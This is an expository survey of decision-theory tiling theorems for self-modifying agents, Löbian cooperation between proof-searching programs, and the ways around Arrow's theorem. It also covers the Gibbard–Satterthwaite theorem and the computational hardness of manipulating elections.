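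The easiest theorem is about an agent using UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem assumes policy fairness, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it. However, this agent never has to trust its later decisions, because it makes them all at the start.

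For UDT 1.0, one can add policy coordination, the assumption that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its responses is also at least as good when judged separately. In one trap this rules out, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and chooses again. It gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now. But Demski and colleagues admit that assuming such traps away amounts to a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's own decisions are good.

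The third and most interesting theorem replaces both assumptions with five others:

- Limited self-modification: a self-modifying action changes the response to one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as pretending to take it, given that the agent was going to respond in the forced way anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax: for any two observations there is a best pair of responses. The agent values its best first response, given that the second will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair", at least as highly as it values the pair itself.
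- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the response it would choose at the second observation on its own belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.

The theorem also has an unlisted condition, that the agent is logically omniscient, which means its beliefs already take account of everything that follows from them.

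1. By fairness, modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as pretending to, given that its later response is the forced one.
2. This is worth no more than the best pair of responses.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, given that the later response will be whichever one belongs to the pair.
4. By action coordination, that is the response the agent would choose later by its usual rule. The agent already knows it will follow the rule, so the condition adds nothing, and what remains is the value of the best ordinary action now.

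This is real progress, because the agent trusts its later self without predicting what it will do and without a stronger theory than its later self has. But much of the difficulty now lies in assuming faith in joint argmax, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The assumptions also involve beliefs about the agent's own expectations. They suggest handling these with Christiano's 2013 scheme, but note that it isn't computationally feasible. The conclusion also excludes only a strict preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might modify itself anyway.

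### Attempts to do without omniscience

Replacing the omniscient agent with a logical inductor creates a new problem, because an updateless agent relies on its initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything before it has had time to compute. Demski and Martín Soto had already tried to combine updatelessness with logical induction, but did not get a tiling theorem. Demski then tried letting different instances of the agent communicate, an idea that had excited Scott Garrabrant. In working notes posted as abramdemski (2025), he reports that his first informal proof was wrong and that he discarded several drafts.

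*Tiling Without Omniscience*, written after September 2025, lets the agent misjudge the value of the best pair by some amount ε and shows that the possible advantage of self-modification then grows by at most ε. If the agent repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and its estimates come to match the rewards it gets, the average error shrinks to zero. The work appears on the personal website of Ed, a mathematics PhD student who gives no surname, and is best treated as a proposal until others have checked it.

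The agent no longer has to be omniscient, but it has to learn reliably, and the argument needs one of three further conditions:

- The probabilities of the agent's responses to one observation do not depend on how it responds to the other, and one of its responses is best whatever the other response is.
- The response the agent actually chooses is best whatever the other response is. The agent can check this condition itself, but may settle for a policy that is not the best overall.
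- The agent commits to trying every pair of ordinary responses infinitely often, though less and less frequently. This gives it evidence about actions it would otherwise never take, which is what the 2013 scheme lacked. It is no use to an agent that decides only once.

These are easier to accept than omniscience, and the first two at least specify what kind of environment is safe. But the conclusion is about long-run averages. Yudkowsky wanted proofs because one bad modification in a million could be a catastrophe, and an average that tends to zero does not rule that out. The commitment to explore is worse in this respect because it requires the agent to keep trying every ordinary action, including any that does irreversible harm.

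Demski has said that he has lost interest in the proof-based approach, and he still prefers this kind of work. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough and that their solutions look less suspicious. He also thinks that maximising expected value describes agents better, and that it makes more sense to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove every action safe. But according to the 2025 paper, tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice, and Demski has said that he knows of nobody else from the earlier work who is still pursuing them. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to remain important for cooperation.

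### Programs that cooperate because they can prove it

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation. It could instead run the other program to see what the other does, but if both do this, neither ever finishes. The post *acausal normalcy* notes that arguments about each other avoid this endless nesting and need much less computation.

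*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to have to wait for the other. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does. From the code, PA proves that *A* is equivalent to □*B*, and *B* to □*A*.

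1. PA proves that □(*A* and *B*) implies both □*A* and □*B*.
2. Since □*B* implies *A* and □*A* implies *B*, PA proves that □(*A* and *B*) implies *A* and *B*.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *A* and *B*.

Each program can therefore find the proof it needs, and both cooperate. No program can exploit a FairBot if PA is sound, because a FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate too.

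The same theorem blocked self-trust because the agent needed □*x* → *x* for every *x*, including false statements. The two FairBots need this implication for only one statement, and their own code makes the implication true. Löb's theorem can also lead to bad outcomes. Two programs that defect if they can prove the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect by the same argument.

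FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could safely defect. Bárász and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof requires PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot would cooperate with a constant defector only if PA proved the false statement that the defector cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects amounts to proving that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but its design again requires a stronger theory.

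These programs search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Andrew Critch (2019) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that stop after proofs of length *k*. Each program can reason about a search as long as its own without running out of space, because a proof can mention the number *k* without carrying out a search of length *k*, and writing *k* down takes only about as many symbols as it has digits. Once *k* is large enough, the proof that both programs cooperate fits within the limit. The two programs can have different code and different limits, provided both limits are large enough. This answers the objection that the result depends on infinite searches, although the required limits could still be very large for programs of realistic size.

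Payor found a simpler way to get the same kind of cooperation. Payor's lemma states that if a theory *T* proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then it proves *x*. The proof is short:

1. *T* proves *x* → (□*x* → *x*), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. So *T* proves □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), by the first two facts about □.
3. Combining this with the assumption, *T* proves □*x* → *x*.
4. By the first fact again, *T* proves □(□*x* → *x*).
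5. Combining this with the assumption, *T* proves *x*.

Unlike the usual proof of Löb's theorem, this proof needs neither a self-referential sentence nor the fact that □*x* implies □□*x*. It needs a stronger assumption, but programs can be designed to satisfy it. Take any number of programs and let *E* be the statement that they all cooperate. Each program cooperates if it can prove □*E* → *E*, meaning that if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. *T* can then prove □(□*E* → *E*) → *E* from the programs' code, and by the lemma *T* proves *E*. If *T* is sound, a program that follows this rule never cooperates unless everyone else does, even if some of the others don't follow it. This is because, by Löb's theorem, *T* proves □*E* → *E* only if it proves *E*.

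## Arrow's theorem: giving up each condition in turn

Two programs in the prisoner's dilemma at least agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. People who have to choose together often agree on much less, and they need a procedure that turns their separate preferences into one decision. Majority voting does this well for two options, but the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that it can fail for three. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B and C:

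| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every option loses to another by two votes to one. In this pattern, called a majority cycle, majority voting gives no best option.

Later writers compared particular voting methods to see how each one behaved. Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, instead listed properties that a reasonable procedure should have and proved that no procedure has them all.

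### The theorem and its proof

In Arrow's setting, a finite group of people each rank the same options, with ties allowed, and a procedure combines their rankings into a collective preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties. This makes it transitive, so if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
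- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always appear in the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

Arrow's theorem states that no procedure meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and at least two people. Majority voting meets them when there are only two options, and a group of one always has a dictator.

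A "dictator" in Arrow's technical sense does not always have power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical committee of three in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever is next to him. Under majority voting Zelig is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator although he only follows others. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator gets his way even when everyone else disagrees, so he cannot merely be following them.

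WordDisk's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* presents a proof adapted from Amartya Sen and Ariel Rubinstein. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do.

1. Power over one pair spreads to every pair. Suppose a group *G* gets A above B whenever all its members prefer A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. Now take any case in which *G*'s members prefer A to C. By independence, we can move B without affecting how A compares with C. Put B between A and C for the members of *G*, and above both for everyone else. Then *G*'s power puts A above B, Pareto puts B above C, and transitivity puts A above C. So *G* gets A above C whatever the others think. Repeating this with other options shows that *G* is decisive.
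2. Every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller one. Split *G* into two parts, *H* and *K*. Let *H* rank the options ABC, *K* rank them CAB, and everyone outside *G* rank them BCA. These are the rankings from the majority cycle. All of *G* prefers A to B, so the collective ranking puts A above B. If it also puts A above C, then *H* has got its way against everyone else, so by step 1 *H* is decisive. If it does not, then C is at least as good as A and therefore above B. Only *K* prefers C to B, so *K* is decisive.
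3. By Pareto, the whole group is decisive. Splitting it again and again leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

There is no doubt that Arrow's theorem is true. Geist and Endriss (2014) report in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* that two researchers have verified proofs of it with proof-checking software. Two others reduced the theorem to its smallest case, two people and three options, and used a program to check that case.

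### Weakening the collective ranking

Arrow eventually defended the social ordering condition by arguing that a choice should not depend on the path taken to it. Majority cycles violate this requirement. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A committee that compares A with B, then B with C, and then the two winners chooses A. If it instead compares A with C, then B with C, and then the two winners, it chooses B.

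Charles Plott pointed out in 1973 that avoiding this does not require a full ranking. It is enough for strict preference to be transitive, even if indifference is not, a condition called quasi-transitivity. There is independent reason to accept this condition, since people's own indifference is often not transitive. Several differences too small to notice can add up to one that people do notice.

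Sen found a quasi-transitive procedure that meets Arrow's other conditions, but noted that few people would want to use it. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014, written in 1969) proves that every such procedure is a "liberum veto oligarchy". A group of oligarchs get whatever they all want, and if they disagree about two options, the collective is indifferent between them.

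For example, suppose a club of five has two oligarchs. One ranks the options ABC and the other CAB. They both prefer A to B, so the club does too, even if the other three members all prefer B. They disagree about C, so the club is indifferent between A and C and between B and C. The club could make everyone an oligarch, which is fair, but then a single objection blocks any preference, so the club would hardly ever decide anything. In a club of a hundred, a proposal that 99 people support and one opposes would end in a tie.

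A weaker requirement is that strict preferences never form a cycle. This still guarantees at least one option that no other option beats, which is all a group needs to make a choice. In small cases, this weakening avoids the impossibility. With four voters and three options, suppose A counts as better than B only if at least three voters prefer it. A cycle would need at least three votes for each of its three comparisons, or nine in total. Each voter can support at most two of the comparisons, because nobody's own ranking is a cycle, so there are at most eight votes. The procedure therefore has no cycles, and no voter can block the other three.

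With four options, the rule can produce a cycle. A cycle now needs twelve votes, and the four voters can supply exactly twelve if they rank the options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. In general, with *k* options, a rule of this kind avoids cycles only if it requires a majority larger than (*k* − 1)/*k*. Once there are as many options as voters, the rule must require unanimity, which gives every voter a veto.

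Other rules have the same problem. *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) describes a 1972 result by Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein. The result adds a condition called positive responsiveness, which roughly means that one changed vote is enough to break a tie. If a procedure satisfies positive responsiveness, Pareto and independence, and never produces a cycle, then somebody has a veto, meaning that whenever that person prefers A to B, the collective ranking cannot put B above A.

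Positive responsiveness is a strong condition, and the four-voter rule violates it. But dropping it helps only when there are few options. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) presents a theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb about procedures that treat all options alike and never penalise an option for gaining support. If the voters are divided into as many groups as there are options, at least one group has a veto. With five options and five equal groups, some fifth of the voters can block the rest. If the procedure also treats voters alike, any fifth can. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) extended the analysis to procedures that favour some options. When there are more options than voters, some voter has a veto over at least a certain share of the pairs of options, and this share approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

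So someone still has special power, but less than a dictator, because a person with a veto can block a result but can't impose one. But we have learned fairly precisely how much power has to concentrate as the requirement on the collective preference gets weaker.

### Restricting the preferences people may have

Arrow accepted that a procedure need not handle preferences that never arise. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own piece, the procedure need not handle someone who wants less. But a realistic restriction does not always help. If three selfish people divide ten slices by majority vote, a division of 5, 5 and 0 loses to 6, 0 and 4, which loses to 0, 4 and 6, which loses to 5, 5 and 0.

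In 1948 Duncan Black published a restriction that does help, which is that preferences must be single-peaked. This means the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose five councillors want to spend 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 thousand pounds on a library, and each prefers amounts closer to their own. Thirty thousand beats any smaller amount because the councillors who want 30, 60 and 90 vote for it. It also beats any larger amount, with the votes of those who want 10, 20 and 30. In general, the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other, beats every other option in a majority vote.

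Black proved that majority vote always produces a full ranking when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. All of Arrow's other conditions hold too, as long as the median voter is not the same person in every case. With an even number of voters, ties can make the ranking inconsistent. If two voters rank the options CAB and BCA, which is single-peaked along the line B, C, A, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin avoided this problem by adding a "phantom" voter whose ranking is fixed in advance. Even without a phantom voter, there is always an option that no other option beats by majority vote.

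This workaround is good where the assumption holds, and people may be able to make it hold more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions David Miller's suggestion that discussion can make people's preferences single-peaked. Christian List and colleagues later found evidence that discussion sometimes moves preferences in that direction. People who talk a question through are more likely to agree on what the question is, even if they still disagree about the answer.

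The assumption becomes much harder to satisfy when options differ in more than one way. Suppose three councillors set budgets for a library and a park. Ann wants to spend 10 thousand on each, Bob wants 20 thousand for the library and 10 thousand for the park, and Cat wants 10 thousand for the library and 20 thousand for the park. Each prefers plans closer to their own, by straight-line distance on a graph of the two budgets. The council starts with the plan in the top row and votes on the others in turn.

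| Library, park | Distance for Ann | Distance for Bob | Distance for Cat | Who prefers it to the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| 15, 15 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | Bob and Cat |
| 15, 6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 14.9 | Ann and Bob |
| 6, 6 | 5.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 | Ann and Cat |

After three majority votes, the council has a plan that all three councillors like less than the one they started with. Voting on each budget separately would give the two medians, 10 and 10, but Bob and Cat both prefer 14 and 14.

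Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that for voters like these, who judge options by distance in two or more dimensions, either some option can't lose a majority vote to any other, or a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. With an odd number of voters, an unbeatable option requires their favourites to be balanced around it in a particular way, which a small change in one person's wishes usually upsets. If the members always vote for the plan they prefer, the chair can set an agenda that leads them to almost any plan, so power is again concentrated, this time in the chair.

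### Adding information about strength of preference

Arrow's procedures use only people's rankings of the options. Arrow left out how strongly people prefer one option to another because he thought there was no meaningful way to compare that strength between people. In 1970 Sen extended the framework by assigning each person a numerical utility for each option, which let him study what happens if such comparisons are possible.

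Sen showed that utilities alone are not enough to escape Arrow's impossibility. Suppose Ann gives A a utility of 3 and B a utility of 1, while Bob gives A 0 and B 1. If we add these up, A wins by 3 to 2. But if nothing connects Bob's units with Ann's, we could multiply his numbers by ten, and B would win by 11 to 3. A procedure that has to give the same answer either way cannot use the strength of anyone's preferences.

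If utilities can be compared between people, many procedures become possible. Utilitarians add them up, which requires comparing one person's gains with another's losses. Another rule, taken from John Rawls, is to choose the option that is best for the worst-off person, which requires comparing how well off people are. If option A gives Ann 10 and Bob 2, and option B gives each of them 5, utilitarians choose A and people following Rawls's rule choose B.

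The difficulty now is to justify treating Ann's 10 as equal to Bob's 10, which Arrow thought nobody could do. Yet people make rough comparisons of this sort all the time, such as when they give up a seat to someone on crutches. Some of those comparisons may be easier to defend than a dictator or a veto is to accept. But voting theory does not supply them, and a government that claimed to have measured everyone's utility would have a great deal of power over the result.

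Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed asking people for grades instead, such as "good" or "poor", and ranking the options by their median grade. This uses no numbers and meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Here the three voters have the same rankings as in the majority cycle:

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | fair | poor |
| 2 | poor | good | fair |
| 3, if generous | good | poor | excellent |
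| 3, if strict | poor | terrible | good |

If voter 3 is generous, A's median grade is good and A wins. If voter 3 is strict, A's median falls to poor, and B and C tie on fair. Voter 3 ranks the options the same way in both cases, so the result depends on what this voter means by "good".

Balinski and Laraki therefore require voters to share a common language of grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2016 result by the entry's author, Michael Morreau, showing that if people's standards may be very different, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. Arrow himself said in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not include the possibility of grading. Assuming a common language of grades is the same kind of assumption as comparable utilities, but it is more modest, because a community might actually share an understanding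 of "good" and "poor".

### Weakening independence

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the hardest of Arrow's conditions to justify. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would have required the collective ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore not to depend on how voters ranked Ralph Nader. Nader was on the ballot, so he was not irrelevant in the ordinary sense.

The best-known method that violates independence is Borda's rule, which gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. With four options, first place is worth four points and last place is worth one. If three voters rank the options ABCD, BACD and BACD, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves B to the bottom, A wins by 10 to 9, although no voter has changed which of A and B they prefer. This also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, an objection Borda reportedly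 answered by saying that his scheme was intended for honest people.

In 2020 Eric Maskin proposed a weaker form of independence that Borda's rule satisfies. It allows the collective ranking of A and B to depend also on which options each voter places between them, which gives some indication of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Maskin showed that Borda's rule is the only one that meets this condition together with Arrow's other conditions, some standard conditions for majority rule and a mild consistency requirement. This result is a structural gain because it replaces an impossibility with an exact description of what is possible.

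Borda's rule may not be a good way to run elections, however. Holliday and Pacuit give an example with five voters. Three prefer A to C and two prefer C to A, so A wins. Then B enters the race. The first three voters rank the candidates ACB and the other two rank them CBA. With two points for first place and one for second, C beats A by 7 points to 6. B comes last but changes the winner, even though most voters rank A first.

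Holliday and Pacuit make a different objection to independence. Suppose three voters rank the options ABC, BAC and CAB. The majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, so we can say without difficulty that A defeats B. Now the second voter swaps A and C, which gives the original majority cycle. Nobody has changed their ranking of A against B, so independence requires that A still defeats B. But the cycle is symmetrical, so under any procedure that treats all voters alike and all options alike, B would also have to defeat C and C defeat A, leaving no winner. The sensible response is to withdraw the judgement that A defeats B, but independence forbids this.

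Their own method, Split Cycle, works as follows:

1. Compare every pair of candidates by majority vote and note the margins.
2. In each majority cycle, find the win or wins with the smallest margin.
3. Discard all of these wins. The remaining wins count as defeats, and any candidate whom nobody defeats is a possible winner.

Suppose six voters rank the candidates ABC, five rank them BCA and four rank them CAB. A beats B by 10 votes to 5, B beats C by 11 to 4, and C beats A by 9 to 6. C's win over A has the smallest margin, so we discard it, and A wins.

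Split Cycle treats all voters and all candidates alike, respects unanimous preferences and always leaves at least one candidate undefeated. A candidate who beats every other in majority votes wins. Split Cycle also prevents a losing candidate from spoiling the election for someone whom most voters prefer to that candidate, as B did to A under Borda's rule. But it gives up two of Arrow's conditions. Changes elsewhere in the rankings can cancel a defeat by creating or strengthening a cycle, though they can never reverse it. The defeats also do not form a ranking, since in the example A defeats B and B defeats C, but A does not defeat C. If several candidates remain undefeated, someone has to break the tie.

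Both concessions are needed to avoid vetoes. If we keep full independence and require only that defeats never form a cycle, vetoes return, by Blau and Deb's theorem. If we keep the ranking and require only that changes elsewhere never reverse a result, a theorem by Nick Baigent implies that somebody has a veto when there are four or more options. Someone who tried each concession separately might reasonably have concluded that neither was worth making.

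Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle declares the most defeats of any method that meets six conditions. Their version of independence mentions cycles and margins explicitly, so one might suspect that they chose the conditions to fit the method. But the argument about the symmetrical cycle gives a separate reason for making an exception for cycles. Steve Eppley and Jobst Heitzig had also described very similar methods on an election-methods mailing list in 2000 and 2004, which suggests that the idea is fairly natural.

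### Nearly meeting the conditions

A group might be content with a procedure that almost always works. If three voters choose their rankings at random, majority voting produces a cycle one time in eighteen. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, calculates that with three options and a very large number of voters the probability approaches

1 − 3 arccos(−1/3)/(2π) ≈ 8.8%.

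Another procedure that respects independence might produce cycles much less often. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out. If *n* voters each pick one of the six strict rankings of three options at random, the theorem implies only that the probability of a cycle is at least 1/6ⁿ, a bound that is negligible in any large election.

Gil Kalai obtained the first result on this question in 2002. He considered procedures for ranking three options in which any two options are equally likely to come out in either order. If such a procedure respects independence and produces a cycle with probability below ε, it differs from some dictatorship with probability at most *K*ε, where the constant *K* does not depend on the number of voters.

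Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, removed the restriction to balanced procedures and three options. He first listed every procedure that respects independence and always produces a ranking when voters submit strict rankings, whether or not it satisfies Pareto. In each of them, the options fall into blocks whose order never changes, whatever the voters want. A block of three or more options has a dictator, or someone whose ranking the procedure always reverses. A block of two can use any rule that gives each option some chance of winning. For example, a committee could always put A and B above C and D, and use majority voting within each pair. This procedure has no dictator, but it ignores even a unanimous preference for C over A. The list therefore also shows that the group gains very little by giving up Pareto.

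Mossel then proved that any procedure that satisfies independence and rarely produces cycles must be close to one on the list. The idea of the proof is that if one voter can decide the outcome between A and B, and a different voter can decide the outcome between B and C, we can choose the remaining preferences to produce a cycle. If both voters are reasonably likely to be in that position, cycles are reasonably likely to occur.

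His lower bound on the probability of a cycle did not depend on the number of voters, but it was extremely small. In *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Keller (2010) increased the bound for three options to a constant times ε³, where ε measures how far the procedure is from having a dictator or violating Pareto. This is the best possible bound apart from logarithmic factors. Allowing rare violations of independence instead of rare cycles does not work either. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, a 2009 paper, reports that a procedure that always gives a ranking and satisfies independence in most cases agrees with a dictator in most cases.

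Majority voting has the lowest probability of a cycle among balanced procedures in which no single voter has much influence, according to a result Mossel describes. So 8.8% is roughly the lowest probability of a cycle that a large group can achieve if it insists on independence and equality and its members vote at random.

Cycles may be very rare if most real voters see the candidates along a single line from left to right. This would not contradict the quantitative theorems, which cover voters who choose independently and are as likely to hold any ranking as its exact reverse. Holliday and Pacuit say that cycles have occurred in some large elections, but that there has been too little research to know how common they are. The theorems do rule out a procedure that makes cycles rare by its design alone, without relying on patterns in voters' preferences.

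The theorems have been useful beyond Arrow's problem. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) uses one of them to prove a result about strategic voting. Mossel also points out a connection with property testing, the study in computer science of whether a few random checks can show that a function nearly has some property. A few random votes are enough to test whether a procedure that respects independence nearly always gives a ranking, and if it does, it must be close to a procedure that always does.

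### The Forest Service's land-use plans

Freeborn and colleagues illustrate their how-to reading of Arrow's theorem with the US Forest Service, which in the mid-1990s had to plan for an oil and gas lease in Shoshone National Forest. They describe the theorem as applying to at least three voters and two alternatives, but it requires at least two voters and three alternatives. Their version is false because majority voting satisfies Arrow's conditions when there are only two alternatives. The error does not affect the example much, because the Forest Service had several plans to choose from and several parties to consult.

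Their account of how it could escape the theorem has a more serious problem. They argue that the required environmental impact statement puts the plans in a natural order, so some plan will beat every other in a majority vote. But that conclusion also requires the parties' preferences to be single-peaked along that order.

Suppose the plans are no drilling, limited drilling and full drilling. An environmental group wants as little drilling as possible. The nearest town likes limited drilling best, but prefers full drilling to none because it needs the jobs. The oil company wants full drilling, but prefers none to limited drilling because a small field would not pay for the road. The plans have a natural order, from least drilling to most, yet no drilling beats limited drilling, limited beats full, and full beats none, each by two votes to one.

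Rearranging the plans would not help, because the three rankings in a majority cycle are not single-peaked along any ordering (Morreau 2025, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). Whichever option we put in the middle is somebody's last choice, and a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle option last. If the parties also care separately about roads, wildlife and jobs, McKelvey's result is another reason to doubt that a single line can represent their preferences.

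Freeborn and colleagues add that the Forest Service can count its vote twice to make the number of voters odd. That gives one party double weight, and it helps only if the preferences are already single-peaked. Even then, the Service would need the extra vote only to guarantee a full ranking, not to find a plan that no majority rejects. These objections don't affect their broader point that the parties could accept a plan as fair without a procedure that meets all of Arrow's conditions.

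### Comparing the routes

Weakening only the requirements on the collective ranking was the least successful way around the theorem, because it led to oligarchies or permanent vetoes, which hardly anyone would choose to be governed by. It was also one of the most informative. The results explain why small repairs to majority voting kept failing, and they made it possible to see that Split Cycle had to relax two conditions at once.

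Single-peakedness passes more of the tests. People can check it, there are reasons to accept it that are independent of Arrow's theorem, and it gives a definite winner. Its main weakness is that it covers only a small part of the original problem. Black's condition is also sufficient but not necessary for majority voting to give a ranking. For instance, if two of three voters always share the same ranking, majority voting gives a ranking whether or not the preferences are single-peaked.

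Assuming that people's utilities can be compared removes the obstacle most completely, but that assumption may be as hard to secure as the original goal. For an ordinary election, Split Cycle requires much less. Voters only have to rank the candidates, and officials only have to count the ballots and break any tie fairly. Rankings are not enough for a government that has to weigh one person's serious illness against a small benefit to thousands of others. It will have to compare people's interests somehow.

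## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: computational hardness as a defence against strategic voting

Arrow's theorem is about how to combine people's rankings, taking those rankings as given. But voters can lie about their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that under almost any voting rule, a voter can sometimes get a better outcome by lying.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that choose a single winner without using chance and let voters submit any ranking of the options. If at least three options can win, and the result depends on more than one person's ballot, then a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. This is called manipulation, and a rule that never rewards it is strategy-proof.

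Suppose a club of five chooses its chair by Borda's rule, with three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. Two members rank the candidates ABCD, two rank them BACD, and one ranks them CABD.

| Ballots | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 12 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| One BACD voter submits BCDA | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Both BACD voters submit BCDA, and both ABCD voters submit ACDB | 8 | 7 | 11 | 4 |

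A wins if everyone votes honestly. One of B's supporters can make B win by ranking A last. If A's supporters all rank B last and B's supporters all rank A last, C wins, although four of the five members prefer both A and B to C.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give several reasons to worry about manipulation, though not everyone thinks it is a problem. Well-informed voters gain influence over the others, people waste effort working out how to vote, and a popular candidate can lose because everyone wrongly expects them to lose.

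One way around the theorem is to restrict voters' preferences. If they are single-peaked, electing the median voter's favourite is strategy-proof. But organisers can't make people's preferences single-peaked, and rejecting ballots that aren't would force some voters to misreport theirs.

Another way is to use chance. *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) describes a rule that draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. Nobody gains by lying, but with ten candidates, one who would beat each of the others wins only one time in five. Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules in which either a single ballot decides the result or only two candidates can win.

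### Making manipulation hard to compute

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, accepted that opportunities to manipulate always exist, but hoped to make them too hard to find. They compared this to cryptography, where reading a message should be easy for the intended recipient and difficult for everyone else.

They imagined a voter who knows all the other ballots and wants a certain candidate to win, and asked whether any ballot the voter could cast would achieve this. With four candidates, the voter can try all 24 possible rankings, but with twenty there are more than two quintillion, so the voter needs a faster method.

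Under many common voting rules, a voter can quickly find a ballot that makes a favoured candidate win, if one exists. The voter puts the favourite first, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can go there without stopping the favourite from winning. If no candidate fits, the favourite can't win. The method works when the points a candidate gets from a ballot depend only on who is ranked below them, because the order of the lower places then can't affect the candidates already placed. Bartholdi and colleagues showed that it works for plurality, where the candidate with the most first places wins, for Borda's rule, and for Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their wins minus losses in pairwise majority votes.

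It fails for second-order Copeland, a rule that chess federations use in some form to break ties. When several candidates have the same Copeland score, the rule adds up the Copeland scores of the opponents each has beaten, and the highest total wins. Raising one candidate on a ballot can therefore help a rival who has beaten that candidate.

Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating second-order Copeland is NP-complete. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For an NP-complete problem, anyone can check a proposed solution efficiently, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. An efficient method for one NP-complete problem would give efficient methods for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

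The proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle into an election. The puzzle is to take a list of clauses, such as "*p* or not-*q* or *r*", and choose which variables are true so that every clause is true.

1. Each clause becomes a candidate who has the same Copeland score as the manipulator's favourite but is three points behind on the tie-break.
2. *p* and not-*p* also become candidates, and the other voters are evenly split between them. The manipulator's ballot therefore decides which of the two beats the other. The same goes for *q* and not-*q*, and so on.
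3. Each clause candidate has beaten the three candidates named in the clause, and gains a tie-break point for each of them who wins the contest in step 2. The clause candidate catches up with the favourite only if all three win.
4. Count a statement as true if its candidate loses. The favourite then stays ahead of every clause candidate exactly when every clause contains a true statement, so anyone who can find the right ballot can solve the puzzle.

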